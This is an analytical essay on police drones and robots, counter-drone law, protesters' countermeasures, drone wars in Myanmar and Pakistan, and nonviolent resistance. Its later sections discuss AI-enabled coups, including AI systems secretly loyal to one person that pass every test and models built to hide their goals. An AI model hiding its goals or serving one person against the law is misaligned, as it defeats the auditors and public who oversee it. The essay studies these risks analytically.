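CTIA, the trade association of the American wireless industry, objected in August, arguing that the FCC had no power to exempt the police from the ban on interference when Congress had chosen not to, and that the orders did too little to protect lawful signals. The FCC had reasoned that police who act under federal supervision share the federal government's immunity. CTIA replied that the police act on their own behalf under these rules, and it asked for a carefully monitored trial first, according to Davis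 Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

Few officers could use the powers at first. By 1 July the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, while more than 1,000 agencies had permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. In October, 29 governors asked the federal government to expand the training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Police can also buy the equipment with money from two federal grant programmes.

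Companies expect a large market for counter-drone equipment. In August 2026 Motorola Solutions completed its $1.5 billion purchase of D-Fend, whose system takes over a drone's radio control and lands the drone in a chosen spot. The company says that this does not disturb other communications, and that customers in more than 30 countries have used the system at airports, stadiums, borders and military bases. These claims come from a press release reproduced in Police Magazine's *Motorola Solutions Completes Acquisition of D-Fend Solutions* (2026). Motorola also competes with Flock in number-plate readers, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's guide *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026). A police department can therefore buy surveillance cameras and defences against other people's drones from the same supplier.

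Under the new powers, police who see a credible threat can bring down a protester's or journalist's drone, but protesters have no matching power against police drones. The federal rules forbid officers to use the powers "solely" to interfere with people exercising their rights to free speech and assembly. An officer who also has a safety reason could therefore still use them, and a drone above a crowd nearly always provides one.

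Britain has made a similar exception for its police, who can obtain authorisation to interfere with property and radio signals to stop drones used in certain crimes. In January 2025 the Home Office's *Police Act 1997 (Authorisations to Interfere with Property)* (2025) added more offences, such as entering a prohibited place. Germany and Australia were considering counter-drone tools for their police in March 2026. The trend extends beyond drones. In October the head of the FCC announced a plan to legalise jamming phones smuggled into prisons, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Loosen Rules For Jamming Cell Phones*.

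### Why a soldier's protection does not carry over

A Ukrainian soldier who jams a drone relies on his army for the jammer, its fuel, and engineers to keep up with new frequencies. A protest movement would have to do all this in secret, without a lawful supplier, while the police looked for the people doing it.

The laws of war also permit soldiers to shoot down enemy drones. A civilian who brings down a police drone is a criminal suspect, and one who uses a gun to do it is no longer unarmed.

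An army can also tolerate a defence that often fails. If jamming stops half the drones that attack a trench, it saves lives. A crowd that wants to avoid identification gains much less from stopping half the cameras above it, because one good picture of a face is enough to identify someone. Commanders also plan for dead and wounded soldiers, but people who bring their children to a march have not agreed to be treated as acceptable losses.

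Even governments have trouble protecting civilians from drones. Paterson and Khalil point out that each counter-drone system covers only a small area and needs constant monitoring, and that no single type works against every drone. A well-defended site therefore needs several systems, each with its own running costs. They also expect that domestic extremists will not be able to match what armies use in Ukraine, even though these groups are willing to break the law. Peaceful protesters would find it even harder to do so.

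### Who should have these means?

Jammers are the strongest case for restriction because they affect people who have nothing to do with the dispute. They can block emergency calls and disrupt aircraft navigation. The British government also reports that criminals increasingly use them to steal cars, burgle homes and shoplift. heise online's *Radio silence* cites the government's warning that a week without satellite navigation and timing could cost the economy up to £7.64 billion. That estimate is for a national outage, which no car thief's jammer could cause, so the risk of blocked emergency calls is a better reason for the ban.

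Official jamming also has side effects. In July 2026 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority issued guidance to airspace users after a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the armed forces and police, according to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026). Advance warning and a duty to report make this jamming safer than unofficial jamming, but it can still cause harm.

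Police also have a serious case for their own powers, because someone else's drone can threaten a crowd. In 2024, American authorities arrested an Arizona teenager who was planning to attack the Phoenix Pride parade with a drone carrying explosives. Paterson and Khalil list several such plots and argue that they have increased sharply over five years. The arrests are real, but the brief is part of a project funded by the Australian Federal Police, which is a reason to read its recommendations with some care.

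People who are stalked or unlawfully watched have a strong claim to be allowed to block tracking. Police officers have used number-plate data to stalk women, so a victim may be hiding from the police. But a jammer would serve her badly even if it were legal. *Information About GPS Jamming* records that in 2012 the FCC's head of enforcement acknowledged that jammers can "disable unwanted GPS tracking", but warned that they can also stop emergency calls, which she would need to make if her stalker came to the door. Her stalker could also buy a jammer if shops sold them freely.

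Under British law, people harassed by a drone are supposed to call the police. A 2021 Act allows officers to order a pilot to land, search for the drone and confiscate it, according to Counsel's *Domestic drone harms*. This is a sensible remedy against a neighbour, but little help when the drone belongs to the police. Even against a neighbour, it is often unavailable. British police received more than 6,000 reports about drones in 2023, and only about 11 per cent of the reported activity was criminal, according to ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism service.

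Masks are easier to defend than jammers because they don't interfere with ambulance communications. Liberty argues that some people feel safe at a protest only with their faces covered, since the police and hostile strangers online may try to identify them. The government answers that masks help people avoid conviction for crimes. Both are right about some of the people in a crowd, and a ban on masks exposes the peaceful majority to identification in order to catch the rest. The case for letting the public wreck drones is much weaker, because whoever brings one down can't control where it lands.

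Unlike most countermeasures, legal limits on surveillance can protect everyone at once without requiring any skill from them. New Hampshire requires police to delete number-plate data within three minutes unless it is connected to a crime, and the ACLU recommends that law as a model. The law costs drivers nothing and endangers nobody, but they have to trust the police to delete the data.

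## Who gains as both sides adapt?

Many countermeasures work only until the other side responds. Jammers that stopped most drones near Bakhmut in 2023 were much less effective two years later, and France rebuilt its broken speed cameras. Anyone who hopes to resist robotic enforcement for years has to keep up with each new version of the machines. Political scientists have a theory about such contests, and conflicts in Myanmar and Pakistan show how weaker groups have fared against states with drones.

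### The price of attacking and the price of stopping an attack

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on attack. If it can spend less, the defence has the advantage, and a small country can hold off a much bigger one. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

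*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) applies the offense-defense balance to any objective, so the concept can cover police drones, which do not usually take territory. For surveillance of a protest, the balance compares what the police must spend to watch the crowd with what the crowd must spend to prevent it. Each objective has its own balance, so keeping a gas drone at a distance may be cheap even where preventing filming is hopeless.

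Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because invaders go around it. Doubling the budget pays for the full wall, which is much more than twice as useful. They argue that in many contests, early increases in spending by both sides help the attacker, who can concentrate on gaps in the defense, while later increases help the defender, who eventually closes all the gaps.

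Their model of software flaws shows the same pattern. An attacker can use a flaw only if the program's owner has not already found it. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the owner misses half of the attacker's five on average, which leaves 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

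Software that detects people might follow this pattern too, with the designer of an adversarial patch as the attacker and the police supplier as the owner. The attacker would then do best while neither side had put much work into finding flaws. However, the model assumes a fixed number of flaws. Nobody knows how many printed patterns can fool a given detector, and if retraining creates new weaknesses, the supplier may never find them all.

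People who try to escape surveillance altogether have to close every gap, like the London drivers who had to pay after a single camera sighting. Partial cover helps them little, and few unarmed movements can achieve complete cover.

### A cost exchange with invented numbers

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple formula for missiles fired at a ship, which also works for drones above a crowd:

expected successes = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

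A is the number of attacking machines, and D is the number of countermeasures, which the defender divides evenly among the machines. P is the chance that one countermeasure stops the machine it is used against, and Q is the chance that a machine does its job if nothing stops it. All the numbers below are invented.

In a hypothetical case, a town's police fly 20 drones, each worth $2,000, over a protest. The protesters have 40 single-use countermeasures, two for each drone, at $250 each. Each countermeasure has a 50 per cent chance of bringing down its drone, so a drone has a one in four chance (0.5²) of surviving both. On average, 15 drones fall and 5 stay up. If four in five of those complete their task, 4 succeed. The police have lost $30,000 in drones and the protesters have spent $10,000, which looks like a three-to-one advantage for the protesters.

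The protesters could still lose because they have less money. If they can raise $50,000 a year and the police can spend $1 million, they run out after five protests, when the police have lost only $150,000. To outlast an opponent with 20 times their budget, they would have to destroy more than $20 worth of drones for every dollar they spend. The 4 successful drones may also have filmed everyone in the square by then.

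If both sides double their numbers, the same share of drones gets through, but that is now 8 drones instead of 4. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe think larger arsenals favour the attacker in missile warfare. With drones, they consider it plausible but far from certain that a defender could eventually fill the air around a target with its own drones. A protest movement could hardly put up that many.

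Now suppose the police's supplier spends $50,000 on a software update that cuts each countermeasure's chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent. A drone then has an 81 per cent chance (0.9²) of surviving both attempts.

| Per protest | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Drones brought down, out of 20 | 15 | About 4 |
| Value of drones lost | $30,000 | $7,600 |
| Cost of countermeasures | $10,000 | $10,000 |
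| Drones that do their job | 4 | 13 |

The protesters now spend more than what they destroy is worth. In a single town, the update would pay for itself at the third protest. If 500 towns have the same drones, the supplier can update them all overnight for $5 per drone. If protesters in all these towns have the same countermeasures, they are left with 20,000 devices that barely work, and replacing them with better ones at the old price would cost $5 million.

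Cheap copying can also help the protesters. Identical drones have identical flaws, so a countermeasure that works in one town works in all 500 until the supplier fixes the flaw. If the countermeasure is a pattern that people can print at home, they can share a new version almost for free. The result then depends mostly on how quickly each side can respond. The supplier has engineers, test drones and footage of every failure, while the protesters may have to wait until the next protest to test a new version.

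The formula treats each attempt as independent, which would be wrong for a jammer that affects several drones at once. It also leaves out replacement times and the harm of going to prison, which for most protesters would be worse than paying for any device.

### The contest between hiding and finding

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) argues that drones have not transformed the balance between weak and strong armies, although some analysts expected them to by giving weak armies a cheap air force. According to the paper, air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, in which sensors and missiles have become so good that whoever is found is likely to be hit. Drones have not ended this contest, because air defences can find them too. Using drones well also requires radar, electronic warfare and trained people, which rich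 states are more likely to have.

Calcara and colleagues test this on wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region that Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over in 2020. They point out that Azerbaijan was the stronger side and had Turkish help, including electronic warfare units and skilled troops, in addition to the Turkish and Israeli drones that many commentators credited for its victory. Armenian forces often moved in large groups, in the open and by daylight, without air defence, and lost about a third of their tanks.

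Azerbaijan had more drones than Armenia and won the war, but fog kept its drones out of the deciding battle, for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range and won.

The study covers only large drones, which usually weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off. Lawfare makes the same argument about Ukraine and quotes a Ukrainian pilot who put the chance of Russia shooting down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone, at 90 per cent. Small FPV drones have since done far more in Ukraine than this research would suggest, partly because they are cheap enough to lose. But both sides have kept adapting, with soldiers moving at night and under trees to avoid being found, and drone makers adding cables and terminal guidance so that jamming matters less.

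### Myanmar

After Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, huge unarmed crowds marched against the coup, and soldiers killed hundreds of protesters within months. Many of the survivors joined new militias or the ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades.

These groups had no air force, but they could buy civilian drones and adapt them to drop explosives. According to Paterson and Khalil, the Chin National Army, one of the ethnic forces, has a special drone unit that also adds anti-jamming technology to off-the-shelf drones. On 27 October 2023, three ethnic armies began a joint offensive in the north-east and used drones heavily against army outposts. In August 2024, one of the three captured Lashio, the seat of a regional military command. Drones and thousands of experienced fighters both contributed to the offensive's success.

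The army then built up its own drone force, and its allies helped it. In April 2025 the group that had taken Lashio handed the city back under pressure from China. YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026) lists Russian jets and Chinese drones among the regime's supports. Burma News International's *Myanmar-Russia joint military drills signal need for resistance forces to stay alert* describes an exercise from 6 to 17 July 2026 that included anti-drone warfare.

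Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports, citing resistance officials, that the army began using FPV drones near the Thai border on 7 November 2026 after heavy infantry losses. Stray artillery shells had also landed in Thailand, and the army had stopped shelling because of Thai warnings. FPV drones let it keep attacking with less risk of another dispute with Thailand.

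The resistance has also adapted. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, another ethnic force, reportedly used electronic warfare to bring down army drones around a besieged air-defence base. Some were large eight-rotor drones carrying food and ammunition to the trapped soldiers, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. A jammer can therefore also help a rebel group against a state, if the group controls enough ground to set one up and defend it.

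*Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) describes another success for cheap weapons. Since 2024, resistance drones costing a few hundred dollars have repeatedly threatened the helicopters that supply isolated garrisons. According to the newsletter, the overall pattern is more certain than any single claim of damage. It adds that jets and gyrocopters continue to bomb, so successful attacks on helicopters would lead to abandoned outposts but not to fewer air strikes.

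YAC News, a minor outlet, put the resistance's share of the country at more than a third in September 2026, though control of territory is hard to measure in a war with so many armed groups. Neither the resistance's early lead in drones nor the army's later move into them was enough to defeat the other side.

### Pakistan's tribal areas

From 2004 to 2014, the United States used armed drones against al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. These groups had little chance of shooting the drones down, so they mainly tried to avoid detection.

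According to Mir's research summary, *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, this did not restore their freedom to operate. After the United States greatly expanded its surveillance and targeting in 2008, both groups lost bases, suffered growing desertions and split into factions. The effects appear to have lasted until 2014. Mir attributes them only partly to the killings. The constant expectation of a strike also "crippled routine movement and communication", and members suspected one another of spying for the drones.

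Precautions against drones also seriously weakened the groups that took them. A commander who stops using the phone and meeting his men is harder to find, but he also has less control over them. New recruits were of little help, because any of them might be an informer.

Mir's journal article, *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, attributes the results to a system for making a population "legible" and acting quickly on the information gathered, and he does not claim that drones always have this effect. In Pakistan, the United States had intercepted communications, a large drone fleet and covert help from Pakistani intelligence. In Yemen, at least until 2013, it had a weak local partner, stricter rules and no sustained aerial surveillance of the areas it targeted, and it struggled to find and strike its targets.

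Other research is less favourable to the drones. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) compared the number of attacks by terrorist groups after strikes that hit a leader with the number after strikes that missed. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 per cent. *The drawbacks of drones* found that strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets.

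These findings conflict less with Mir's than they appear to. Rigterink compares hits with misses, but a group that has just survived a miss also fears drones, so her comparison can't measure the effect of that fear, which is a large part of Mir's explanation. Mir and a colleague found that violence by the two groups fell substantially in the Waziristan region, where the drones flew, while the second study found an increase in cities. The drones may have made it much harder to run bases and training camps but not stopped small cells from bombing a market.

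Mir's evidence has weaknesses too. Some of it comes from interviews with American officials and former fighters, who may misremember or have reasons to exaggerate what the drones did. Pakistan's army also fought the same groups on the ground, so it is difficult to separate the drones' effects from the army's. Still, none of these studies suggests that precautions restored the freedom the groups had before 2008.

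Police in their own country can often meet Mir's two conditions more easily than the CIA could in Waziristan. They have address registers, phone records and number-plate databases, and a patrol car is usually minutes away. Because police already have these ways to find and reach people, a drone adds less to their capabilities and avoiding it achieves less.

The armed groups in Pakistan eventually got drones of their own. RSIS's *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones’ Diffusion into Pakistan’s Threat Landscape* reports that al-Qaeda trained Pakistani jihadist groups to convert commercial quadcopters for spying and attacks. For a time the Pakistan Taliban avoided claiming responsibility for its drone attacks because it feared a public backlash and more pressure from the security forces.

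The groups in both countries are armed movements with hidden supply routes and members who were prepared to kill and die. Myanmar's resistance also holds large areas where it can repair equipment and train people. Unarmed people using countermeasures could therefore expect to achieve less against state drones than these groups did.

### Does cheap technology spread power?

One view is that cheap drones move power away from governments. Paterson and Khalil write that a technology once reserved for states is now available to nearly anyone with a credit card and a data signal. Their best example is Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian rebel group that produced its own drones using 3D-printed parts. They say these drones played an important role in the advance that overthrew the Assad government in December 2024.

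CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, adds that advantages are hard to keep when so much drone technology is commercial, because the enemy can buy the same parts. It thinks this is partly why drones had given neither Russia nor Ukraine a decisive edge.

The opposing view is that adaptation favours whoever has factories, data and engineers. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) name AI experts, large data sets and chip-making as the key resources for autonomous weapons, and note that a handful of countries have dominated all three. The CNAS report also contains some evidence for this view. Russia quickly adopted cheap commercial and home-made attack drones, but Ukraine could not fully match Russia's military drones, which depend on specialised technology.

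The second view does not require the technology to stay rare. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect autonomous weapons to be sold worldwide and consider attempts to restrict the hardware futile. But if every government can buy them, power spreads among governments and not necessarily to the people they govern. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that, without careful safeguards, weapons that replace soldiers threaten representative government.

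Movements that use cheap drones also depend on the companies that make them. Paterson and Khalil estimate that the Chinese company DJI has about 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones. A movement can lose its supply if a government closes a border or the manufacturer changes its software. Printing frames at home does not solve this, because motors, chips and batteries still have to come from elsewhere.

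The first view seems right about acquiring a first generation of drones, and the second about keeping up afterwards. Keeping up is harder for unarmed people because they usually can't legally buy or test the countermeasures that would affect a crowd's surroundings, while police can buy improvements that others have already tested in war.

The most useful evidence would be a record, over several rounds, of how long each new countermeasure keeps working against the same authority and how much each side spends. If cheap technology spreads power, the weaker side should be able to replace a countermeasure about as quickly as the authority defeats it, without its costs rising much faster than the authority's. If the outcome depends on factories and engineers, each new countermeasure should work for a shorter time or cost more than the last. The comparison should include rounds in which the weaker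 side lost its foreign suppliers, because otherwise the results might only reflect foreign support.

No protest so far has produced such a record. The farmers' kites at Shambhu worked for an afternoon, and in Tirana tear-gas drones apparently flew again the day after one came down, but two incidents are too few to show a trend. Police could supply much of the missing information by publishing how many drones they lose, why, and how soon they replace them.

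## If machines cannot refuse orders, what power does an unarmed population keep?

Unarmed movements have mostly won because soldiers, officials, workers or business owners stopped cooperating with the government. They have seldom overthrown one by breaking its equipment. Police robots matter here, even if no crowd ever disables one, because they may let a government do without some of the people who could refuse to cooperate.

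### How unarmed movements have won

The best-known evidence comes from two American political scientists, Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, who spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. Before the study, Chenoweth believed in the strategic logic of armed resistance, according to The Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019).

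In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. They defined a campaign as a series of organised events aimed at one target over time, such as a year of marches and strikes for the same goal, so a single march did not count. They judged success by comparing what a movement had demanded with what it got. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the count to 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended.

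| Campaigns | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth give two main explanations for the gap. Unarmed movements attract more people, because joining one requires no weapon and fewer moral compromises. Violence against them also tends to backfire. When police shoot unarmed marchers, more people join the movement, foreign governments may impose sanctions, and some of the regime's supporters turn away from it.

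Among an unarmed population's sources of power, defection is the one that depends on human enforcers. A soldier facing armed rebels is in danger if he does not shoot, and if he surrenders, they may torture or kill him. An unarmed crowd does not threaten him, so he has less to fear from refusing, although his own side may still punish him. Chenoweth's example is Serbia in 2000, where security forces disobeyed orders to shoot at demonstrators. Large movements that draw on many parts of society have the best chance of causing such refusals.

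Soldiers do not always refuse orders. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a movement may have less leverage over opponents who differ from it in language, religion and culture. Those differences were large at the Gaza fence in 2018, where Israeli soldiers shot at protesters. In Bahrain in 2011, the government crushed a nonviolent movement.

### How far to trust the success rates

The comparison covers only major campaigns, so a movement that the police broke up in its first week probably never entered the data. If that happens more often to unarmed movements than to armed ones, the true gap is smaller. A campaign also counts as nonviolent if it relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods, so some of the successes may have included riots. The data do not show how much those riots helped or hurt.

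Movements also choose their methods. People may be more likely to march against a weak or hesitant government and to take up arms against a ruthless one, in which case the government explains part of the difference in success rates. Chenoweth answers that nonviolent campaigns still do much better after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. Those controls address the obvious differences between governments, but a government's willingness to give way is hard to measure.

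It is also uncertain whether soldiers bring a government down by changing sides or change sides because they can see it falling. Probably both happen at about the same time. If soldiers often defect because the government is already falling, replacing them with machines would protect it less than the argument about defection implies, because whatever made it look doomed would remain.

### Why fewer movements have won since 2010

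From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 per cent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in each decade, with a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s. The rate has since fallen to about half that peak. Robots can hardly be the cause, because few police forces in the 2010s had machines that could use force on a crowd.

Chenoweth considers several explanations. Governments have learned from earlier revolutions, and some now infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they gain wide support. But Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements, which have become smaller. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Movements have also come to rely on street demonstrations and neglect general strikes and other mass refusals, which disrupt a government more.

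Many activists know Chenoweth's work for the finding that authoritarian governments have almost always yielded once a movement got 3.5 per cent of the population to take part in a peak event. In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), one organiser calls it "kind of a golden rule". In a country of 50 million, 3.5 per cent is 1.75 million people, while the recent average of 1.3 per cent is 650,000. The finding comes from cases in which every government had to send people to face the crowd, so it may not hold for a government that can send machines.

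### The argument that machines remove defection

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell argued that cheap, simple weapons such as the rifle give ordinary people a chance, while expensive ones such as tanks and bombers favour despots. The economist Noah Smith made a similar argument about drones in 2014. He wrote that guns had made rulers depend on large numbers of ordinary soldiers, and that robot armies could end that dependence.

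For people without arms, the price of a weapon matters less than how many people a ruler has to persuade to use it. This limits Orwell's test, by which the small drone ought to be a democratic weapon because almost anyone can afford one.

Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, addressed this question in a March 2016 essay on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. She started from a theory that leaders stay in office by satisfying a "winning coalition", the group whose support they need. Police and soldiers need pay, status and other favours, and can turn on a leader who stops providing them. A weapon that chooses its own targets, linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity, would need no such rewards. A leader could also use it to frighten the rest of the coalition instead of rewarding them. Governments that could not build such weapons could buy them.

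Roff considered the objection that leaders need large institutions made up of people who want something in return. She agreed that this has always been true, but replied that every system of oppression so far has relied on people to do the terrorising, so we can't infer from history how an automated one would fare. She also allowed that people might rise up anyway, and thought the outcome would depend on the regime's technology and on whether it had natural resources or foreign aid to live on.

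Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of these people. A small group might then seize power even in an established democracy. It might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups.

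Forethought's scenario requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. The police machines of 2026 are far from meeting the second requirement. But the effect on defection begins much earlier, as a reader commented below Roff's essay. Riot-control robots that still needed remote operators would require fewer people than a line of riot police. The operators could work in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists would guard them and a digital system would record everything they did.

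Suppose, for illustration, that a security service has 10,000 members and 100 of them would carry out any order. Those 100 could not clear 50,000 demonstrators from a square on foot. If each supervised ten armed drones, they would command 1,000 machines, and the ruler would need the other 9,900 members only to stay out of the way. Those members might still intervene, since they have guns and know where the operators work, so a ruler who relied on the 100 would have a strong motive to dismiss or disarm the rest.

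Using foreign operators also makes refusal less likely, and it requires no new technology. A pilot with no relatives in the city below has one less reason to refuse an order. Haiti's drone campaign, for example, relies partly on a private contractor.

### Who still has to cooperate?

People have to fly or supervise today's police drones, repair them, and supply their parts and software. A strike by a few dozen technicians could ground a fleet within weeks. Suppliers can act faster, as SpaceX did when it restricted the satellite service that Ukrainian drone crews relied on.

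However, these people are few, and a government can choose them carefully and pay them well. A movement that wants them to refuse also has trouble reaching them. Demonstrators can talk to the officer in front of them, who may see a cousin or an old teacher in a big enough crowd, but they can't talk to a technician in a locked depot or a software supplier abroad.

A government can replace soldiers with machines more easily than it can do without the wider economy. Machines cost money, which most governments raise by taxing workers. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to voice support for the movement against apartheid. In Sudan in 2019, professional associations and unions stopped cooperating with the government, and the dictator Omar al-Bashir fell. Neither victory depended only on what soldiers did when facing a crowd.

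Automation could also weaken strikes. Forethought warns that a government with enough AI workers could ignore strikers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But such robots still need a lot of technical progress before they can match people at every task. A ruler who lives on oil money or foreign aid needs the population less even without robots.

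These dependencies will probably disappear at different speeds. Clearing a square is a much narrower task than running ports, hospitals and power stations, so a government could automate its riot police years before it could automate its economy. During those years, a crowd in a square would have much less influence over the people who enforce orders, but a general strike would still hurt the government. Drones are also less useful against a strike, because there is little point in dropping tear gas on people who have stayed at home. The police could still use phone records and cameras to find the organisers and threaten them one at a time. But the neglect of strikes that Chenoweth describes looks like a more serious mistake in a country with police robots than in one without them.

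### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

Designers could try to build refusal into the machines. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, even against the instructions of the person in charge, and refuse to help with a coup. This would have one advantage over relying on soldiers to refuse, because a rule in the software would apply to every machine at once, whereas a mutiny has to spread from one frightened person to the next.

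Whoever controls the robots' software can change it more easily than anyone can change a conscript's conscience, and a supplier can update a thousand robots overnight. Forethought describes how a safeguard might fail without anyone openly removing it. In one scenario, a military buys robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. In some situations, the robots then follow an illegal order. In another scenario, a popular president demands that AI systems in government put presidential directives first and carry out only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

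Designers might also make the system secretly loyal to one person, so that it passes every test but serves that person at a critical moment. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but thinks some are harder to remove than others. A government could buy its military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Outside auditors could check the machines for hidden loyalties before they enter service. This seems more promising than a rule inside each robot, because a leader would have to win over several organisations, and some of their staff might object. The safeguard would still depend on people refusing, but they would be engineers and auditors before deployment instead of soldiers in the street.

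A robot that obeyed the law perfectly would also do little to protect protesters where the law forbids protest. In many countries an order to clear a square is legal. A soldier may refuse it because he thinks it is wrong, but the robot would carry it out.

### Would machines show more restraint than soldiers?

The case for defection can overstate soldiers' reluctance to kill. Governments carried out mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones between 1955 and 2013, according to figures from Chenoweth in Waging Nonviolence (2017), a news site about protest movements. Governments therefore found enough people willing to kill in nearly a quarter of the nonviolent campaigns.

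Some scholars think autonomous weapons could do better than soldiers. Roff names Arkin, who argued in 2009 that such weapons would protect a country's own forces, and Müller and Simpson, who argued in 2014 that they would be better than soldiers at sparing civilians and keeping force in proportion. The same reasoning applies to policing. A robot does not panic or take revenge for a colleague, and it need not shoot first to save itself. If its owners had programmed it never to use live ammunition on unarmed people, it would not have fired on the crowd at the Gaza fence, whatever people were shouting. It could also record every command, which would make it harder for commanders to deny their orders.

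This is a good argument for a government that wants restraint and can't get it from its own police. Many killings at protests probably happen because a frightened or angry officer does more than his orders allow, and machines could prevent many of those deaths. They would also end the opposite case, in which officers do less than their orders demand, as in Serbia. Both changes make force follow orders more closely, so the benefit depends on who gives the orders. A city with courts and elections might well be safer with such robots. Under a ruler prepared to order a massacre, their obedience would remove one of the few remaining obstacles to it.

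Restraint can also help a ruler stay in power. Repression backfires when it provokes outrage, and the reader who commented on Roff's essay suggested that robots could suppress protests without creating powerful symbols. An officer operating a robot remotely can use gas where a frightened officer on the street might shoot, and gas rarely creates martyrs. Fewer people would die, but the movement might also lose the anger that made earlier ones grow. But many people find police robots themselves alarming. Gizmodo reports that the New York police ended a contract for a robot dog early in 2021 after it appeared with officers outside a public housing block. Film of a machine hurting an unarmed person might therefore cause more anger than film of an officer doing the same.

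### Stopping armed robots before police have them

People who object to police robots can act before the machines arrive, while officials still have to ask for permission and money. San Francisco is the clearest example.

A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for using it. Har and Lauer (2022) report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* that on 29 November 2022 San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted eight to three to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative remained. Supporters could point to Dallas, where police used a robot in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead and injured nine other people.

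After a fierce public backlash, the supervisors reversed themselves the next week. They voted unanimously to temporarily ban robots from using lethal force and sent the question back to a committee, writes Wessling, a reporter for the trade publication The Robot Report. Across the bay, Oakland had dropped a similar plan within a week of a public outcry, according to EFF.

Residents in both cities got their way within days, without touching a machine. They could do this because the law required the police to announce their plans and because the supervisors have to face voters. Drivers in Ontario and opponents of Flock cameras in American towns also won through politicians who wanted their votes. Such victories may not last, since by 2023 New York's new mayor, a former police officer, had welcomed four robot dogs back.

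Several bills would turn such decisions into law. The Massachusetts House passed the broadest of them by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and it went to a Senate committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). It would forbid people to make, sell, own or operate a robot or drone with a weapon attached. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* counts chemical irritants and projectiles as weapons, along with guns and explosives, and sets a minimum of 18 months in custody. But police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats, as Athol Daily News reports in *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). That exception would probably have covered the Dallas killing. A New York bill exempted the police and the military altogether, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

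Bills with such wide exemptions protect people from armed neighbours and terrorists, which is a sensible aim after several drone plots. They do little to protect people from the police, and they leave the state as the only lawful owner of armed robots.

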